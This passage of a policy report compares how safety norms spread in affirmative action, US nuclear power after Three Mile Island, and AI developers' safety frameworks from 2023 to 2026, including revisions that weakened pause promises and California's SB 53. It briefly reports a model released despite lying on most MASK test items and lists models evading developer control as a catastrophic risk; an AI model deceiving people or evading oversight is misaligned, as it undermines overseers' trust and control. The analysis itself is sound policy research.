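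Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of the law. Workplaces come under the federal affirmative action rules when their company wins a government contract, and they can leave when it no longer has one. Miller estimated the effect of the rules by using the different dates on which workplaces entered and left. Entering raised the Black share of employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points over five years. The share continued to grow at a similar pace after the rules no longer applied. Miller thinks this is partly because employers had learned better ways of screening applicants and had no reason to give them up.

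That is some of the clearest evidence of internalisation in these cases, because it concerns conduct and the legal duty had ended. But the change was small. Equal employment offices went from almost none to 40% of Dobbin and Sutton's employers in about twenty years, while the conduct the law was aimed at changed by less than one percentage point in five years. The two figures measure different things in different samples, so their ratio is meaningless, but anyone who used the spread of offices to estimate the change in conduct would badly misjudge the law's effect.

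Researchers could measure the change in hiring only because the government had collected a separate record of results since the 1960s. Edelman also notes that personnel rules are easier to change than a company's core technology, and easier to separate from what people actually do. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish may be symbols of the same kind. To find out, researchers would need a record of the tests developers ran and the releases they held back, as well as a count of frameworks.

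## An industry with few deciders: American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American cities and employers number in the thousands, but only a few dozen companies have ever run American nuclear power plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, all of them joined an organisation through which they inspect one another. The industry and its regulator also counted how often reactors shut down unexpectedly, so we can compare formal adoption with conduct. If having few deciders were enough to make safety practices spread quickly, they should have spread quickly in this industry.

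### One accident, two responses

On 28 March 1979 a minor malfunction at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania left a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the utilities' research institute, explained that the instruments made the system appear to be overfilling. The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

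The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, responded to the accident with a long list of new requirements. Operators received the approved version twenty months after the accident, in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980). Carrying out the requirements took much longer and has no single completion date. Around 1990, the NRC's *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Power Plants* still tracked which plants had finished. Other safety problems also lingered. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that in 1985 and 1986 the NRC identified more problems affecting whole groups of plants than it resolved, and that resolving one took from several months to ten years or more.

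The utilities organised themselves much faster. One of their leaders later told the NRC that by April and May of 1979 many in the industry had seen that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation directly responsible for running or building an American commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously since the start. INPO had 27 members in 2007, and rather more in its early years, before many utilities merged. The curve of formal adoption is therefore a vertical step from zero to 100%.

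Having few deciders probably made that step easier, but it was not the only reason. Roger Mattson, who led the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident, noted after a meeting in August 1979 that INPO membership would probably be a condition of joining the utilities' planned mutual insurance scheme. In Bass's terms, outside influence (p) was very high from the start. New types of company have joined more slowly. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the first developer of advanced reactors joined in July 2026.

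### How INPO puts pressure on its members

INPO membership brought inspections, without which joining could easily have been symbolic compliance, like some of the equal employment offices of the 1970s. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, some from other utilities, visits each plant. They watch the staff at work, test the control room crew in a simulator and compare what they see with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together. These often go beyond what the law requires. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

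At the end of the visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive and privately rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for their own plants. An executive who knew little about reactors could now see how far a plant fell short of excellence.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, and the NRC learns a plant's results only if the plant chooses to share them. But the industry's mutual insurer may read the reports on the utilities it covers. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

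Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how an industry with "appalling" safety practices changed so much. The title refers to the fear that an accident at any one plant could close them all. A company normally gains when a rival fails, but after Three Mile Island each utility's investment depended on the worst-run plant in the country. That gave utilities a reason to inspect each other strictly. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, lawbreakers don't report one another, but a utility with problems of its own still had good reason to want its neighbour's fixed. Because the reports were confidential, neither had to fear exposure.

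INPO also helped utilities learn from each other's experience. Serious accidents are too rare for utilities to learn much from, but small faults are common, and by 2007 American plants were sending INPO more than 2,000 reports of such faults a year. When one plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect their own generators before those failed. AI developers could learn from reports of minor failures in the same way.

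### Twenty years of unplanned shutdowns

INPO's ratings can't show how much the industry improved, because INPO kept raising its standards and the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed about the same. A better measure is the number of automatic scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns that happen when instruments detect a reading outside safe limits. Each scram shows the safety system working, but frequent scrams mean equipment keeps failing or staff keep making mistakes.

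In the table below, the 1980 figure comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), an industry summary, and the 1983 figure comes from Eisenhut's *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*, an NRC memo. Heltemes's *Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips* (1985) reports that the rate of all scrams, automatic and manual, fell by 9% in 1984, and automatic ones are assumed to have fallen equally. The 1988 figure is based on a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that scrams per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 since 1980. The letter accompanies Taylor's memo *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989). Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports a fall of almost 90% by 1995, and the last two figures come from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*.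 In the right-hand column, 0.5 scrams a year, roughly the level of 2000, counts as the end of the improvement.

| Year | Automatic scrams per reactor | Share of the improvement completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 7.3 | 0% |
| 1983 | 5.6 | 25% |
| 1984 | about 5.1 | 32% |
| 1988 | about 2.1 | 76% |
| 1995 | about 0.8 | 96% |
| 1999 | 0.64 | 98% |
| 2000 | 0.52 | nearly 100% |

The improvement follows a shallow S-curve. The industry made about 8% of the total improvement each year up to 1983, 11% each year between 1984 and 1988, and 3% each year from 1988 to 1995. A logistic curve through the 1984 and 1988 figures has a rate k of 0.48 per year. It passes the halfway mark in 1985 and takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%.

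Early improvement may have been slower than the table suggests. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, while Eisenhut counts them per calendar year. Reactors in the early 1980s ran only about 60% of the time, or about 5,300 hours a year, so 5.6 scrams a year would be about 7.4 per 7,000 hours. On that basis, the scram rate had not improved by 1983, and the curve is a much clearer S, flat for four years and then falling steeply.

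All the utilities joined INPO in 1979, but they made half of the improvement in conduct only by about 1985 and 90% of it by the early 1990s. The lag was about six years to the middle of the curve and more than ten to the point where it flattened. Having few deciders let the industry adopt the norms formally almost at once, but its conduct still changed slowly.

INPO needed much of that time to build ways to put pressure on its members. In May 1980 Pat Haggerty, who had served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, told chief executives that they needed a quantitative measure of each utility's progress. By 1983 most utilities had chosen their own indicators. They did not agree on a common set until 1985, and they then set goals for 1990. By the end of that year INPO expected to have evaluated most operating plants at least four times, according to *INPO and the industry*.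 Scrams thus fell most steeply when chief executives had a rating, common indicators and a target. Joint bodies of AI developers might also need years to agree on what to measure.

NRC staff later fitted an exponential curve instead to the same kind of data. In *Development of an Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, Travers (2001) shows scrams declining exponentially between 1988 and 2000, most steeply at the start. The decline could still be part of an S-curve, because the last part of a logistic curve is almost exponential and the data begin after the steepest years.

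Observers also mistook pauses in improvement for its limit. In mid-1989 the NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* found that six of seven indicators, all but automatic scrams, had levelled off or risen slightly. In 2000 Nuclear Engineering International published *A limit to improvement?*, on whether plants worldwide had reached the limit of what they could achieve. American scrams then fell further, by almost half, to 0.29 per reactor in 2008. The decline was uneven, and scrams rose to 0.75 per reactor in 2003, when a blackout hit the north-eastern United States.

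When scrams are this rare, the choice of average matters. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes scrams as "virtually zero" in 1997, though the NRC's average was still 0.64 per reactor two years later. The two figures are compatible if the institute, like INPO, uses the median, the middle plant in the ranking. If scrams occur at random and average 0.64 per reactor, about 53% of reactors have none in a given year (e^(−0.64)), so the median is zero. An industry that publishes only its median can therefore report zero scrams while almost half its reactors have at least one.

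### Did fewer shutdowns mean safer conduct?

Pate, who was proud of the falling numbers, warned the NRC against relying on them. An operator who knows that the regulator is counting scrams may hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it. Pate wrote that operators had been slow to shut down reactors in several incidents since early 1988, but he could not directly blame the NRC. In another case, the NRC pressed a plant to shorten its list of outstanding repairs, and the plant's staff became reluctant to report new defects. Taylor, then acting head of the NRC's staff, denied that misuse of the figures was widespread but planned to issue clearer guidance.

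Other measures, which an operator can't improve by hesitating to press a button, suggest that conduct did change. Between 1980 and 1997 workers' collective radiation dose fell by 79% at boiling water reactors and by 70% at pressurised water reactors, the two American designs. The rate of industrial accidents fell by nearly 80%.

### Regulation, equipment and money

It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at once, so there are no non-members for comparison, and all of them faced new NRC rules in the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) criticises the NRC's own working climate but credits the agency with restoring a good safety culture at several plants. Pate argued that scrams were clearly falling before the NRC took up the scram indicator. But the NRC began using quantitative indicators in 1984, and scrams still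 averaged 5.6 in 1983, so most of the fall came when both bodies were monitoring plants.

The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes stricter enforcement after the accident and then a backlash in Congress in the 1990s. Scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) remained low through that decade, which suggests utilities had their own reasons to avoid them by then. This is weaker evidence than the spread of equal employment offices under President Reagan, because the NRC could still fine an operator or close a plant. Travers is probably right to credit both the industry and its regulator.

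Peer inspection was not the only way to reach a low scram rate. Heltemes made a rough comparison of the United States with France, Japan, West Germany and Sweden and found fewer scrams in all four. American utilities in the early 1980s may therefore have been catching up with rates that other countries had already reached.

Better equipment explains part of the improvement. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 study, collected more than 100 remedies, including design changes that mainly made the water supply, turbines and electrical systems more reliable. Managers had to decide to buy and maintain this equipment, so it doesn't really compete with changed habits as an explanation. The age of the plants is a more serious alternative. More than 40 new plants entered service after 1980, and new reactors tend to scram often while their crews find the faults. As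 these plants matured, the national average scram rate would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits, although wear in old plants should have raised it.

Reactors also spent more time running, which gave them more chances to scram. Figures from Idaho National Laboratory imply that they ran 72% of the time in 1988 and 85% in 1999. Scrams therefore fell even more per hour of operation than per year.

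The strongest rival explanation is that utilities had a commercial reason to keep the new habits. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so a utility that prevents scrams sells more electricity. According to INPO, plants produced 63% of their maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by 2007. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that the safety improvements at first raised the cost of running plants, but that costs later stabilised and then fell, from 1.76 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990 to 1.36 cents in 1996. An AI developer who delays a release for safety tests usually loses revenue, and so may change less readily than the utilities did.

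### The hole at Davis-Besse

The real test of a safety norm is whether a company does a check that costs money when no outsider would notice if it didn't. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. Similar leaks had corroded parts at other plants since the early 1980s, but workers can examine the lid properly only when the reactor is shut down. The NRC had wanted Davis-Besse to inspect it by the end of 2001, and the plant's owner had persuaded the agency to wait until February 2002.

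The industry was doing well by the usual measures, even though Davis-Besse's reactor had been running with a hole in its lid. The average reactor had 0.44 scrams in the 2002 fiscal year, fewer than in any of the three years before. INPO's ratings did not capture the danger either. A rating of 5 means a substantially reduced margin of safety. INPO reported in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse never got one.

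The case shows that a member of INPO could neglect a basic inspection more than twenty years after joining, and that neither the regulator nor the other utilities stopped it in time, though one plant in about a hundred doesn't prove that the whole industry had slipped. INPO called the discovery "a defining moment" and blamed it partly on the plant's safety culture. It asked every plant to take its managers through the case, to assess its own respect for nuclear safety periodically and to investigate any abnormal reading that staff could not readily explain. All of them had done so by 2007. In November 2004, a quarter of a century after founding INPO, the industry also published principles for a strong safety culture, and INPO began to judge plants by them the following year.

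## Voluntary safety frameworks at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks between September 2023 and February 2025, before any law required it. They had not had an accident like Three Mile Island, which threatened all nuclear utilities and was followed within months by the founding of INPO, the utilities' own safety organization. The idea for the frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models have dangerous abilities. A typical framework names abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

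### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The text set no penalty for missing the deadline. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

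The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the twelve frameworks, mostly from the developers' own websites.

| Date | Event | Frameworks so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| 21 May 2024 | *Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments* | 3 |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver (South Korea) | 4 |
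| 2 July 2024 | Magic (a coding start-up) | 5 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | 6 |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 7 |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | 8 |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | 9 |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI (draft); *Paris summit opens* | 10 |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere (Canada) | 11 |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | 12 |

The total was still twelve in September 2026. Counting xAI from February 2025 is generous, because it had published only a draft by then. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025.

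### Twelve out of how many?

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, twelve (60%) have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are borderline cases, because IBM summarised its existing rules for AI and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting them would raise the share to 70%.

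But several signatories are far from the frontier, and two companies near it, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine leading developers chosen mainly for how capable their models are. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have a framework, and the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) do not.

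Weighting developers by computing power or use would make more sense, since a framework at OpenAI affects far more people than one at Cohere. No comparable figures for all nine turned up, so the last row of the table uses assumed weights. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each w times as large as each of the other six, their combined share is 3w/(3w + 6), which is one half when w is 2. The table assumes that w is 5.

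| Share with a framework | Just before Seoul | End of 2024 | Since 17 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty Seoul signatories | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Nine leading developers | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| The same nine, with the first three counted five times | 71% | 71% | 81% |

The weighted curve has almost no slow start because the three developers that are probably the largest adopted frameworks first. If they are at least twice as large as the others, developers making up half of the industry by weight had a framework before any company signed the Seoul commitments.

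### A forecast from the end of 2024

A forecaster at the end of 2024 would have had data on five adoptions. The cumulative totals at the end of each quarter, starting in September 2023, were 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5. If the total n follows a logistic curve with ceiling M, then ln(n/(M − n)) plotted against time is a straight line with slope k. The fit below is the best straight line through the six points for a chosen value of M.

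| Assumed ceiling (M) | k per year | Forecast for March 2025 | Forecast for December 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.72 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 1.52 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 8.4 | 20.1 | 40.9 |
| Actual number | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All three curves fit the early totals about equally well, so the data provide almost no information about the ceiling. All three also predicted seven or eight frameworks by March 2025, which was far too low. A forecaster who knew that the total would stop at twelve would still have expected only seven by then.

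With a ceiling of 20, the curve reaches its halfway point in late July 2025 and takes 2.9 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The actual total reached ten, half the ceiling, on 10 February. Leaving out Magic, a start-up that hadn't yet signed the commitments when it published, moves the forecast halfway point to late November. Five adoptions are too few to support a forecast if one small company can shift it by four months, and the apparent S-shape of the early data may well be chance.

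### Deadlines or peers?

The timing of the jump is more informative than the fitted curve. With a ceiling of 20, the curve implies about 0.3 new frameworks per fifteen days in early February 2025, but seven companies published frameworks in the fifteen days from 3 to 17 February.

None of the remaining eight signatories had published a framework by September 2026. If companies had been copying each other, the pressure on those eight should have been strongest once twelve had published. At the fitted rate, the chance that none of the eight would follow by September 2026 was well under one in a thousand. A deadline explains both the initial rush and the lack of later frameworks. In Bass's terms, outside influence (p) rose sharply for about two weeks and then fell to almost nothing, whereas p is constant in his equation.

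Earlier frameworks also appeared near summits, though the pattern is looser. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain asked several leading companies to outline their safety policies before the first AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic published its framework six weeks before that summit, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. With three summits in fifteen months, it would not be surprising for one or two frameworks to appear this close to a summit by chance.

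Peers may still have influenced who signed. Sixteen companies made the promise on the same day, and a large developer would have found it awkward to stay out when its main rivals were in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices, may also have helped its members publish frameworks. All six companies that belonged to it in 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have published one, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. The forum also published a brief on what a framework contains. But its members are among the richest and most closely watched signatories, and three of the six waited until the last week before the Paris summit to publish.

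Most of the response to the Seoul deadline came within a few days, much as it did when Britain's seat belt law took effect. Unlike the seat belt law, the Seoul deadline called for only a document, and two-fifths of the group missed it.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025 and again in December. It looked for nine elements it had first found in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

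| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |
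| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

The elements that bind a company least are the most common. Every framework includes a process for changing the framework, but in March only seven set out when the company would stop developing a model.

The total number of elements present rose from 84 to 89 out of a possible 108. Three of the five additions are at Cohere and Nvidia, which had each published only one version of their framework. METR must have read those frameworks differently the second time, so these three additions are not evidence of progress.

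There is no good evidence that the deadline led companies to publish thinner frameworks. In METR's March comparison, the five early frameworks had 7.8 of the nine elements on average, and the seven from February 2025 had 6.4. But METR took its list of elements from the first three frameworks, so those three were bound to have all nine. The other two early frameworks, from Naver and Magic, averaged only 6. G42 and Microsoft met the deadline with frameworks that had all nine elements.

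A framework can include an element and still commit the company to very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in how often the company will run tests, how much margin it leaves below a threshold, and whether it would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

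Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks qualified major decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes the kind of risk management they were scoring. They also held a young industry to the standard of one with decades of accidents behind it, which is hard to meet. A fairer comparison is with what other AI developers have already promised. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If peer influence were strong, companies would probably have copied more of each other's better clauses.

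### Outside testing and reports on models

Outside testing and model reports don't seem to have dated records like those for frameworks, so only snapshots are possible. In grading risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's panel considered what companies had done with their current flagship models, including whether they let independent experts test them before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The four companies without a framework all received an F.

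That suggests that companies with a framework test more. It doesn't show that the framework is the cause, because a company that takes safety seriously would probably both adopt a framework and test more. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, so it can't easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it.

Promises and practice can even move in opposite directions. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. According to Zhu, the second version left this to the company's discretion. Yet the institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

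In computer security, written commitments are more often ahead of practice than behind it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on this point. They did best on marking AI-generated content, which outsiders can see. British motorists similarly wore seat belts in the front long before they wore them in the back.

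The leading companies now routinely publish reports on individual models, but not always on time. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher writes that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects was already the model behind the updated Deep Think. According to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, openness rose at first and then declined, so reporting in general has not followed an S-curve either.

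### Revisions that weakened promises

Companies also rewrite their frameworks, and by September 2026 seven of the twelve had published at least two versions. Zhu traced each commitment from one version to the next across twelve revisions. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. When these additions are included, those 230 changes make up 48% of the total.

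Claude models did much of the coding, including the coding of Anthropic's own policy. Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no second person independently checked the results. Two other Claude models, given a sample of fifty cases, found slightly less weakening than Zhu had, but weakening still made up more than three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments. The table leaves out two small revisions by xAI.

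| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | list of changes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | list of changes |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | none |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | announcement |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | list of changes |
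| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | announcement |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | list of changes |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | list of changes |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | announcement |

Developers often leave the most important changes out of their explanations. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped both the number and the dates, but the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Microsoft made 21 changes and listed six items in its explanation. Naver did say that it was replacing a single performance-based test with separate criteria for context, use and impact. Its old rule had called for a new evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

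In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, but the new text covered only those that exceeded them. Meta's 2026 revision was much more open and added more commitments than any other.

xAI gave no reasons for any of its revisions, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly. Its August 2025 framework set an unusually clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk.

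Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the company. From these explanations, readers could not fully identify 64% of the significant changes, and for 30% the explanations gave no hint. Readers could not fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write such summaries may be keener to describe what is new.

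### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 is the most disputed. The original policy set safety levels for increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix on commitments relating to competitors.

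Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, a staff member who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding one could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

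In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Gallagher makes a similar argument, and adds that a company which writes its own rules and judges its own compliance will tend to settle conflicts between its promises and its returns in its own favour. Gallagher's example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that the company had intended to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

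The argument that the early promises were badly designed has some merit. A developer that must stop if a test finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it, just as a reactor operator has a reason to hesitate before an emergency shutdown if the regulator is counting them. A pause might also achieve little if rivals carried on. Risk reports that outsiders review could be more useful than a promise that a company would probably break.

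But this defence covers only part of what changed. It doesn't explain why readers of Anthropic's announcement could not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes, including 27 they could not identify at all. One of those 27 ended a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. The defence also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed a number from a threshold.

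The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic in weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally, and that some companies now make these promises depend on what competitors do. All four were among the eight companies that METR credited in December 2025 with conditions for halting development. So as few as four companies may still have that promise at its original strength, even though there are still twelve frameworks. American seat belt use similarly slipped back after the first state laws, and roadside surveys recorded the decline, but counting frameworks does not show whether their promises have weakened.

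Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind now say they support the option of a joint pause. The institute points out that each would stop only if several well-resourced companies, in both the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. In Young's threshold model, this is a group in which everyone's threshold is close to 100%, so nobody moves first even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

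### The Paris Call

Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. In September 2026, leading AI and technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

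Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories included only four of the twelve companies with a safety framework and three of the nine leading developers graded by the Future of Life Institute. One of those three, Mistral, had promised a framework in Seoul but still had none when the institute published its grades in July 2026.

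The signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, shared warnings about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, but they had a deadline, and seven companies published their safety frameworks within a week of it. If the deadline mattered more than the promise, companies will act on the Paris Call slowly and at scattered times unless its sponsors add one. The call remains open to new signatories.

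## AI developers under binding law, 2025 to 2026

Safety frameworks became compulsory in California on 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. Twelve developers had already published one, the last of them more than ten months earlier, and no other developer had done so by September 2026. The law had therefore not increased the number of developers with frameworks, so any effect must have been on what developers wrote in them or on how they tested and contained their models.

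### What SB 53 requires

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have put duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" to shut models down completely. Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built the report's recommendations into SB 53 in July 2025, according to his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025.

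Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explain the reasoning behind it. Rules that come too early may lock in methods that don't work, while rules that come too late may leave the public exposed. The purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for better rules. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check what they claim. (One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.)

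A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether it does. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says developers must also send periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

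Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, lists the qualifying causes, which include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

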